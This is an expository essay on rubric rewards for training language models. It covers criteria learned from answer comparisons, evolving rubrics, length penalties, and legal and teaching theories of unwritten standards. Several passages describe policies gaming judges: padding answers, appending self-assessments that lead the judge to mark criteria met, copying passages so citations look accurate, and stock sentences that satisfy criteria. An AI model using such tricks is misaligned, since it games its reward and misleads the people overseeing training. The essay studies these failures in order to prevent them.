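The new criterion is harder to apply than the others because the judge has to check every claim instead of finding one passage. Absence criteria also reward a blank answer, which contradicts nothing and makes no false claims. It would now score 1.8 ÷ 3.8 = 0.47, up from 0.31. If absence criteria carried most of the weight, the policy could learn to write as little as possible.

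### Comparing current answers to find missing criteria

Someone had noticed the false claims in E, so the physician could add that criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for such gaps in the rubric throughout training.

In one example, a student asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for saying that the gas turns limewater milky. Two answers say this and get full marks. One also makes the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. The rubric can't distinguish between the two answers, but comparing them shows what it is missing.

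Their method repeats four steps during training:

1. The current policy and a control model both answer the question. The control is either the starting model or the previous version of the policy.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the policy and one from the control. It turns useful differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria and gives each a weight. Its instructions ask it to look for signs of gaming and to use only features that appear in the answers.
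3. A model merges overlapping criteria, leaving about eight.
4. The judge scores the policy's answers on the human-written criteria and the new ones together.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,500 general questions and, separately, on 1,864 expert questions in science and mathematics. The AlpacaEval columns below show win rates, with or without an adjustment for length, after training on the general questions. The other columns show results after training on the expert questions.

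| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | New expert questions | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
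| The same, plus criteria drawn from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

Criteria from comparisons did best in every column, but the gains are much smaller after adjusting for length. Human-written criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but the whole gain disappeared after the adjustment. Adding criteria from comparisons raised it by another 8.6 points, or 2.4 after the adjustment. Much of the improvement therefore went with longer answers, as the study by Mahmoud and colleagues would suggest. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so judges' preference for length can't explain the improvement there, but that improvement was only 1.9 points.

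Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, some written and some missing, and prove that:

error in the direction of training ≤ a constant × total weight of the missing criteria

The constant depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in the model. Adding a missing criterion lowers this upper limit on the error, but the proof applies only to criteria in the true set. A mistaken criterion can make the error larger, and a developer can't use the proof to recognise one. If an expert's approval depends on how clues fit together, as Polanyi argued, a weighted sum may also be the wrong way to represent it.

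### Replacing criteria as the policy improves

The model writing a rubric may miss a criterion because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *DR Tulu*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. Before training, they ran a web search for each question and gave the results to the model that wrote the question's initial rubric. They kept these initial criteria throughout training.

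During training, GPT-4.1 read each group of answers and the sources the policy had found, then proposed additional criteria. Positive criteria rewarded useful information that some answers contained, and negative criteria penalised faults, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look more accurate. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained on the single request "Write a survey paper about RAG" (a technique that lets models look up documents), and some answers unexpectedly contained computer code. After the rubric gained a criterion against irrelevant code, fewer answers contained it.

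The searches helped in experiments with fixed rubrics. After 500 training steps, the model's average score on four tests rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on a search, 55.6 with criteria a model wrote from memory, and 54.8 with one general set of instructions. In a longer experiment, removing the changing criteria lowered average performance by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The finished model averaged 65.6, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning, but most of that improvement came from the rest of the training.

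Shao and colleagues also found that the runs with the highest training reward did not always do best on the tests. They suspect that the policy learned the preferences of the judge used in training and that the tests emphasised things the rubrics left out. A developer who chose between rubrics by the reward each produced could therefore pick the worse one.

To limit the cost of judging, their method drops an added criterion when every answer in the group gets the same verdict on it. It keeps a fixed number of the rest, choosing those whose verdicts vary most. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variation is:

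standard deviation = √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of answers that meet the criterion. If 8 of 16 diagnoses state their uncertainty, the standard deviation is 0.50. If 1 of the 16 recommends a dangerous drug, the standard deviation for the criterion against that drug is only 0.24. When space is short, the method would keep the criterion about uncertainty and drop the one about the drug. In medicine, the physician should put criteria about rare, serious faults among the permanent ones.

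As training succeeds, more answers meet the criteria that once separated good from bad. Suppose 12 of 16 diagnoses get full marks. Training with the rubric still makes the policy write less like the other four, but the rubric can't distinguish between the 12. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) therefore looks for criteria that separate the best answers from one another. According to Mahmoud and colleagues' summary, it found that mistakes in the reward matter most among the highest-scoring answers. This makes sense because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. The physician could apply this by reading pairs of diagnoses with full marks and explaining why she prefers one. She might notice that only one addresses whether the blood test was done too early to rule out a heart attack.

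### Discouraging tricks directly

Some faults recur across questions, so a developer can guard against them before finding them through a comparison. In *AdvancedIF*, Meta's research on instruction following, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe policies that learned to write long assessments of their own answers, which led the judge model to mark the criteria as met. The researchers then added criteria against such tricks to the reward.

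Their system also included a model trained on expert-written rubrics to generate new ones, and a judge trained on human verdicts. The whole system raised the score of Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model, by 6.7 percentage points on a test with 1,645 conversations and expert-written rubrics, so the gain doesn't show how much the added criteria contributed. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, fixed general criteria that were also meant to prevent gaming lowered the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 2 points and raised the length-adjusted one by 2.3.

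Another approach is to charge the policy for length. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings with criteria that changed during training. Citing Mahmoud and colleagues, they added this term, with a weight of its own, to the reward:

length term = 1 − (length of the reasoning ÷ a reference length)

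The reasoning reportedly settled at a stable length. The length term discourages padding, but it applies equally to useful words. A physician would want the policy to shorten its reasoning by leaving out irrelevant diseases, but the length term would reward it just as much for leaving out why a heart attack is unlikely. The reward for meeting the essential criterion therefore has to exceed the length penalty for the words needed to meet it.

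### Whether an added criterion still records approval

In Rezaei et al.'s method, a model finds a difference between two answers, decides that it matters, writes a criterion and sets its weight. The method has no step for expert approval. Shao et al. and Yu et al. also leave these decisions to models, and Yu et al. use a single model to write, weight and judge the criteria.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the added criteria reflect what experts want. In the study by Rezaei and colleagues, policies trained with these criteria scored higher on new questions whose criteria were all human-written. But a policy can meet more written criteria while its answers get worse, as happened with HealthBench.

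An expert might object that, in a chemistry example from the same study, much of the available credit came from criteria no chemist had written. The question asks for an economical way to make a certain compound from glyoxal, a simple chemical. The human-written rubric has 14 criteria that award points, worth 51 in total, and six that deduct points for mistakes. The model added 13 criteria worth 43 points, or 46% of the available credit.

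Some of the added criteria change the original rubric in ways that are easy to miss. The human-written rubric gives 5 points for identifying the hazards of each step, and the model's additions give 4 more for much the same thing. The original rubric requires glyoxal as the starting material, while one new criterion allows a different material if the answer justifies it. Several new criteria combine three or four requirements, and judges often give credit too easily for criteria worded this way. In the list printed for the other version of the method, several criteria concern the protection of human nerve cells, which a chemist would quickly see is irrelevant to the question. That error may have come from preparing the figure rather than from the training.

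Reviewing every addition would take too long. The method adds about eight criteria each time training reaches one of the 1,864 expert questions, so three passes through the questions generate around 45,000. Reviewing them at one minute each would take an expert about 750 hours. The developer could instead group similar criteria and show the physician a few from each group, along with every criterion that affects an essential one or often changes which diagnosis ranks first.

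For each criterion she reviews, the physician could make these checks:

1. She reads the two diagnoses that prompted the criterion and picks the better one before she sees the criterion, so that its wording can't sway her. If the criterion favours the diagnosis she rejected, she needs a good reason to keep it.
2. She checks that the criterion suits this patient, makes one demand, and neither repeats nor weakens an existing criterion.
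3. She tries to defeat it, as she did with her own draft rules.
4. She checks its weight against the others by comparing diagnoses that meet different criteria.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a method that uses such comparisons to set weights, starting with all possible weights and removing those that would contradict a person's choices. If none remain, no weighted sum of the existing criteria can reproduce that person's judgement, which may be a sign that a criterion is missing. The study concludes that even weights derived this way need a separate check.

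A criterion that passes these checks can reflect the physician's approval even though a model wrote it, because she has examined which diagnoses it would reward. If nobody has examined this, the criterion is only a model's prediction of what experts would want.

Even good individual criteria can add up to a bad rubric, so she should also compare whole diagnoses during training. The developer could regularly show her 50 pairs, each with one diagnosis from the current policy and one from the untrained model, without revealing which is which. At the median speed of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, this would take about an hour and a half. Including a few pairs she has judged before would help reveal any drift in her standards.

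Suppose the current policy's diagnosis scores higher on the rubric in 43 of the 50 pairs, but the expert prefers it in only 11. Given the margin of error, her true rate is between about 11% and 33%, so the gap is far too large to be chance, and the developer should pause the training. The expert can then apply the written criteria herself to the pairs where her preference differs from the rubric's result. If she finds that the current policy's diagnoses fail criteria the judge marked as met, the judge or the wording needs repair. If she agrees with the judge's verdicts and still prefers the other diagnosis, the weights are wrong or a criterion is missing, and her reasons for preferring it are the best place to start looking.

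## What stays unwritten, and how law and teaching deal with it

The physician can add a criterion every time she finds a gap in her rubric and still prefer some diagnoses for reasons the rubric doesn't contain. It may be that nobody has written the missing criterion yet, that nobody could have written it before the case arose, or that no text could convey what she responds to. These explanations are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies, and the arguments for some are stronger than for others.

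### Criteria nobody has written yet

The physician's rubric left out the timing of blood tests because everyone she works with took it for granted. When a diagnosis relied on a test done too early, she could state the problem in one sentence. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. People could put it into words, but they keep it secret or don't realise that someone else lacks it.

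The position paper *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) describes something similar among software engineers, who learn from being on call how a particular system tends to fail. Li calls this operational metis, after the Greek word for practical knowledge, and expects AI to absorb it gradually. Gaps of this kind certainly exist and are the easiest to repair, but someone has to notice each one, and nobody can tell how many remain.

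### Criteria nobody could write in advance

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that some questions about a rule have no answer until a case raises them. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. The rule's words don't settle the doubtful cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding them.

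In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart explains why careful drafting can't remove the doubtful cases. He now calls this feature of rules their open texture. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully decided what they want. A council that bans vehicles has chosen quiet over the convenience of drivers, but nobody thought of children in electric toy cars, so the council hasn't decided whether quiet matters more than their pleasure. It has to make that new choice when the first toy car arrives.

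The physician could face the same problem. Suppose the policy proposes ruling out a heart attack with an angiogram, an X-ray examination in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries. It would settle the question, but it carries a small risk of serious harm, and the heart tracing already points to pericarditis. When she wrote "Rules out the dangerous alternative", she was thinking of diagnoses that ignored the danger. She had not decided how much risk a patient should bear to exclude it. Writing the rubric for one patient doesn't prevent this problem, because she knew the patient's chart but not what the policy would propose.

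Rule-makers can avoid such choices by fixing the meaning of every word beforehand, but Hart objected that they would be settling future cases "in the dark". He thought rules work best where one feature of an act matters so much that few other facts could change the verdict. His example is killing, where the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. "Does not deny a fever that the nurse recorded" is a good rubric item for the same reason. "Adequately considers the alternatives" is more like the legal duty to take reasonable care, because what it requires depends on the circumstances. Drivers who stop, look and listen usually take enough care and lose little by it, but the delay matters more if they are rushing a bleeding man to hospital.

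Hart's argument is strong, but it concerns only when a decision can be written down. Once the physician has read the diagnosis and decided about the angiogram, she can record that decision for next time.

### Whether plain words need a purpose

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, denied that words alone settle even the clear cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asks whether the rule against vehicles in the park should keep out a working army truck that patriots want to mount there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the answer is far from obvious. Fuller thinks an ordinary car is easy to classify because any likely purpose of the rule, such as quiet or safety, would exclude it.

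He also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could free the passenger, fine the other man and still be faithful to the law.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, accepts that a rule's words can lead to a bad result, but notes that Fuller's truck is a good example only because the word "vehicle" already covers trucks. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule relevant. Words therefore carry some meaning before anyone asks about the rule's purpose. Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, saw an apparently strong consensus among legal theorists in Hart's favor.

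The chest-pain case has a parallel to the two men in the station. Suppose one criterion for a diagnosis is that it "discusses a heart attack". One diagnosis says only "a heart attack seems unlikely". Another never uses the term but explains that two blood tests, six hours apart, showed no damage to the heart muscle. A literal judge would pass the empty sentence and fail the real explanation. If the physician adds a sentence about the criterion's purpose, the judge is more likely to get both right. But the judge then has more discretion, as with any appeal to the spirit of a rule.

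### Whether some knowledge has no written form

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil whose teacher tells him to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil could misunderstand that explanation and any that followed.

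Wittgenstein stated the problem as a paradox. *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes him as saying that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because whatever the pupil did, some reading of the rule would allow it. Hart made a related point about canons of interpretation, the rules lawyers use for reading other rules. Canons reduce doubt but can't end it, because they need interpretation themselves. The physician would run into the same regress if she tried to define "adequately". She could require a finding that makes a heart attack unlikely, but then she would have to define "finding" and "unlikely".

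According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein challenges the idea that there are any facts about what words mean. A rubric writer can accept the more modest view that people count by twos in the same way because they share a training and a practice. Li likewise takes Wittgenstein to have shown that a community's practice fixes what a rule means in a new case.

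No rubric can therefore contain everything its reader needs. This is true even of a criterion as simple as "names two alternative diagnoses", which a judge can apply by counting. The regress proves that every text depends on a competent reader, so it gives no special reason to distrust rubrics.

Collins makes a narrower claim about what people can't write down. Besides relational knowledge, he describes somatic knowledge, which lies in the body and brain. One example is the balance of Polanyi's cyclist, which scientists can describe even though riders can't use the description. He thinks collective knowledge is the only kind that people can't state explicitly. It belongs to a society and changes with it, and people acquire it by living among others who have it. Knowing how to ride in a particular city's traffic is an example.

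The physician relies on this kind of collective knowledge when she senses how brief a reason her colleagues will accept for a young, healthy patient. She could list what they accepted last year, but a newcomer could not tell from the list what they would accept for an unfamiliar kind of patient.

Li goes further and argues that formalising some knowledge destroys it. In Li's example, an oncologist plans treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. The oncologist learns what "quality of life" means to the patient partly by talking about it, and the conversation changes the patient's own understanding. Li supports the argument with social theory and examples but no experiments. Even if the argument is true of the conversation, it applies poorly to a written diagnosis, which does not change while the physician reads it.

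### What markers do with written criteria

Teachers' long experience of marking with published criteria supports some of these doubts. In a 2009 paper on preset criteria, the education researcher Royce Sadler describes two recurring difficulties. A marker may find a piece of work excellent as a whole although it does only moderately well on each criterion, or the reverse. A piece may also have an important strength or flaw that none of the criteria cover. The marker can add a criterion for it, but the next piece may have a different strength or flaw that the list still omits.

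In 2011, Sue Bloxham and her colleagues reported on 12 lecturers who thought aloud while marking. Many first judged the work as a whole, and those who used the written criteria mostly did so afterwards, to check or justify that judgment. In *Let's Stop the Pretence of Consistent Marking* (2016), the researchers found that 24 experienced assessors from four disciplines differed in which qualities they noticed and how they ranked them.

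Written criteria still help markers agree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and language models grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam marked by two groups. Grades were spread over 5.25 points in the group without a marking scheme and 2.94 points in the group with one. Unwritten criteria probably explain only part of the remaining spread, because markers also differ in how strict they are.

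### What the judge brings to the text

A developer can reasonably answer these doubts by pointing out that a criterion doesn't have to state what its reader already knows, and that a language model has learned from far more medical writing than any newcomer to the physician's department. Schauer, an American lawyer, gives a comparable example from law. He understands more of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, than of a French provision on freedom of expression, which he knows much more about, because he shares a language and its conventions with the people who wrote the New Zealand statute. A model that grades answers may likewise have learned that an early blood test proves little. The criterion could then refer to that knowledge without spelling it out: "Rules out a heart attack as a careful emergency physician would."

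An experiment in Nagl's survey suggests how much a judge can supply without written guidance. GPT-5 graded German law exams, and its agreement with human graders was scored from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Without a marking scheme or sample solution, its agreement was already well above chance, at 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law. With them, it rose by about 0.3 in each subject, to 0.60 and 0.91. The sample was small, with 71 take-home answers and 16 from a mock exam, and the same material made a later model, GPT-5.1, agree less with the graders. How much a criterion has to spell out may depend on the judge, so the developer should test both the short version and the full one against the physician's verdicts.

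The objection to this reply is that nobody has approved the interpretation the judge supplies. If the criterion refers to a standard without spelling it out, the judge's reading of "careful" decides the reward, and the physician has never seen that reading. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, makes the same objection to training models from general principles such as "good for humanity", because the models are left to interpret them. Hart thought someone must take responsibility for each doubtful case, and a judge model can't. Li adds that a diagnosis signed by a physician is a different social act from an identical one produced by an algorithm, because the physician answers for it.

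The judge may also have learned another community's conventions. Schauer recalls that umpires in baseball's two major leagues used to call strikes differently under the same rule book. Nagl describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners disagreed on a point that the grading regulation did not cover. Of 26 language models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible. If the physician's department is stricter than most hospitals, a judge that has learned the common view will consistently be too lenient by its standards, and she won't find the reason in the rubric.

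She can partly answer this objection by checking the judge's verdicts, much as a senior doctor learns to trust a junior one by reviewing enough of their cases. A sample of verdicts will cover common kinds of diagnosis but may miss rare ones. Her approval also no longer applies when the developer replaces the judge. Nagl cites a study in which model updates changed judges' severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

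### Attaching decided cases to a criterion

Courts give a vague statute content by deciding cases under it, and Caputo proposes that AI developers do the same with principles. Under precedent, each decision guides later ones on similar facts, so after enough decisions people can predict how a court will treat a new case by finding the nearest old ones. Caputo also draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people can agree about a case while disagreeing about the reason. Two physicians might both reject a diagnosis that relies on an early blood test, one because the patient could die and the other because the argument is unsound.

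The physician could attach decided cases to "adequately considers a heart attack".

| How the diagnosis deals with a heart attack | Verdict | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cites one normal blood test, taken an hour after the pain began | Fail | Too early to show damage |
| Cites two normal tests, six hours apart | Pass | Damage would have shown by the second |
| Proposes an angiogram | Fail | Safer tests would settle the question |

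Suppose the policy then cites one normal test, taken ten hours after the pain began. A judge that looked only at the verdicts might fail this answer, because the diagnosis that passed cited two tests. The answer should pass, because the physician's reasons indicate that timing matters. Hart describes the same uncertainty with a father who bares his head in church and tells his son to copy him. The son has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses or how fast he moves.

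Caputo suggests having a language model generate applications of a principle so people can mark the ones that match what they mean. He has not tested this, and he worries that a model will mostly produce typical cases. The policy's own answers are probably a better source of difficult cases. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, report that legal reasoning from precedent has inspired several methods for AI, but they think AI systems can't yet make the complex value judgements it requires.

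Decided cases make the reward more predictable for similar diagnoses but less stable over time, because each new decision changes it. Nagl says that examiners who correct a rubric during marking should regrade every script it affects. A developer can rescore stored answers but can't easily undo training that used the old scores. When cases conflict, the physician has to decide which one prevails.

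The method is fairly easy to audit because the judge can cite a case as the basis for its verdict, and the physician can check whether the comparison makes sense. However, the cited case may not be what produced the verdict.

### A general standard against avoidance

In 1889, a New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit from the grandfather he had killed. Schauer notes that the majority and the dissent agreed that the plain meaning of the statute on wills gave Palmer the property. The majority still refused to let him have it.

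Some taxpayers, often with professional advice, try to satisfy the words of the law while defeating its purpose. Many tax systems therefore have a general standard that denies tax benefits to transactions whose only real purpose is to reduce tax. In a 1999 article on formalism in tax law, David Weisbach argued that such a standard lets the specific rules stay simple, because their drafters don't have to foresee every scheme.

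The physician could add, "A passage earns no credit if its only use is to satisfy a criterion." The judge can't tell why the policy wrote a passage, so the physician should give it two tests to apply to the text: whether the same sentence could appear unchanged in the diagnosis of any other patient with chest pain, and whether a colleague would lose anything if someone deleted it. A stock sentence dismissing a heart attack fails both tests, as would many of the safety warnings that became common in the reward-hacking study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

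A tax adviser can read the standard and decide not to take the risk. The policy normally learns about it only when the judge catches a trick. Suppose a trick adds 0.3 to the score whenever the judge misses it, and the judge catches it 20% of the time. If getting caught only cancels the gain, the trick still adds 0.24 on average. To make it unprofitable, the penalty has to satisfy:

0.2 × penalty > 0.8 × 0.3

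The penalty must exceed 1.2, which is impossible when scores run from 0 to 1. If the judge catches half the tricks, a penalty just above 0.3 is enough, so the developer should improve detection before raising the penalty.

This standard makes the reward less predictable, because a sound diagnosis of a simple case may contain a useful stock sentence. It can also make mistakes harder to trace, because a judge that has misread an ordinary criterion might justify its verdict by calling the passage avoidance. The developer can limit this by requiring the judge to quote the passage and name the criterion the passage was meant to satisfy, and by having the physician review a sample of these verdicts.

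### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

In comparative judgement, examiners look at two pieces of work and choose the better one, without giving either a mark. Alastair Pollitt described a version for educational assessment in 2012. A statistical model turns many such choices into a scale:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(quality of A − quality of B))

If examiners prefer diagnosis A to B by 9 to 1, and B to D by 3 to 1, the model predicts that they would prefer A to D by 27 to 1. It can therefore place A and D on the same scale even if nobody has compared them. Pollitt's version uses early results to pair pieces of similar quality, because those comparisons give the most information.

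The physician doesn't have to explain her choices, so criteria she has never written down can still affect the result. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* recovered the intended order of answers better by comparing them than by applying rubrics, although much of their preference was associated with answer length.

Training needs far more comparisons than the physician could make. Sixteen answers to each question form 120 pairs, so 20,000 questions would require 2.4 million comparisons. A judge model could make them, but without written criteria its own unstated preferences would determine the reward. The developer could reduce the number to 16 per question by having the judge compare each answer with one that the physician has approved.

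Nagl objects that comparing candidates doesn't produce a grade that would hold in a different group. This matters less for GRPO, which uses only differences within a group. But if all 16 diagnoses in a group overlook a heart attack, comparing them still rewards the least bad one. A gate on the essential criterion would give all of them 0.

The greater drawback of a bare preference is that it is hard to audit. It comes with no reasons, so a student can't contest it and the physician can't tell whether the judge chose the sounder diagnosis or the longer one. The ranking may be consistent, but nobody can say beforehand what an answer must do to win. Nagl, who acknowledges that his own work on rubric judges may bias him, notes that nobody has tested comparing answers with a fixed example and giving a reason for each criterion. That combination might recover some of what a bare preference hides.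 On American law exams, using the professor's rubric to compare answers was no better than using it to score them.

### Letting the expert overrule the score

German law treats a marking scheme as an aid, and examiners may depart from it. Nagl explains that, as conditions of this freedom, they must read every script personally, apply the same standards to all of them, give the essential reasons for each grade and reconsider it if the candidate raises a substantiated objection. Courts can also check whether an examiner has marked a defensible answer as wrong.

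A Polish study in Nagl's survey illustrates why an expert might need the power to override a rubric's score. A language model graded three model-written judgments from a professional legal exam, using the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The physician should likewise be able to give 0 to a diagnosis that meets every criterion but recommends a drug that would kill the patient.

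Overruling a score in an exam corrects that candidate's result, but in training it changes the score of only one answer among hundreds of thousands. If the physician overrules one score in 1,000, the other 999 still shape the policy. Her decision has much more effect if she turns it into a criterion or a decided case, which the judge can apply to every answer.

She also has to choose which diagnoses to read, since 500 would take her about 17 hours at two minutes each. Nagl recommends sending examiners the answers that take an unforeseen path, contradict themselves or contain something the judge couldn't assess, even if the judge is confident. The developer could add a random sample of high-scoring diagnoses, since a confident mistake may show none of these signs.

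This remedy reduces predictability more than the other three, because the score depends on which diagnoses the physician happens to read and how she judges them that day. Nagl suggests limiting any overall component to, say, a tenth of the points and requiring a written reason. That limit suits qualities such as elegance, but it would have lowered the Polish scores only to between 75 and 80. For dangerous errors, the physician needs the power to cancel the whole score, perhaps with a second physician's agreement.

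An audit depends on the records the physician keeps. Nagl proposes keeping the judge's original score and every human change, with the reason for the change and one of three labels: a correction to how the judge applied a criterion, a change to the rubric, or an individual decision. The physician should reach her own verdict before she sees the judge's score, because second graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. If she makes the same individual decision about several similar diagnoses, she probably needs to write a new criterion.
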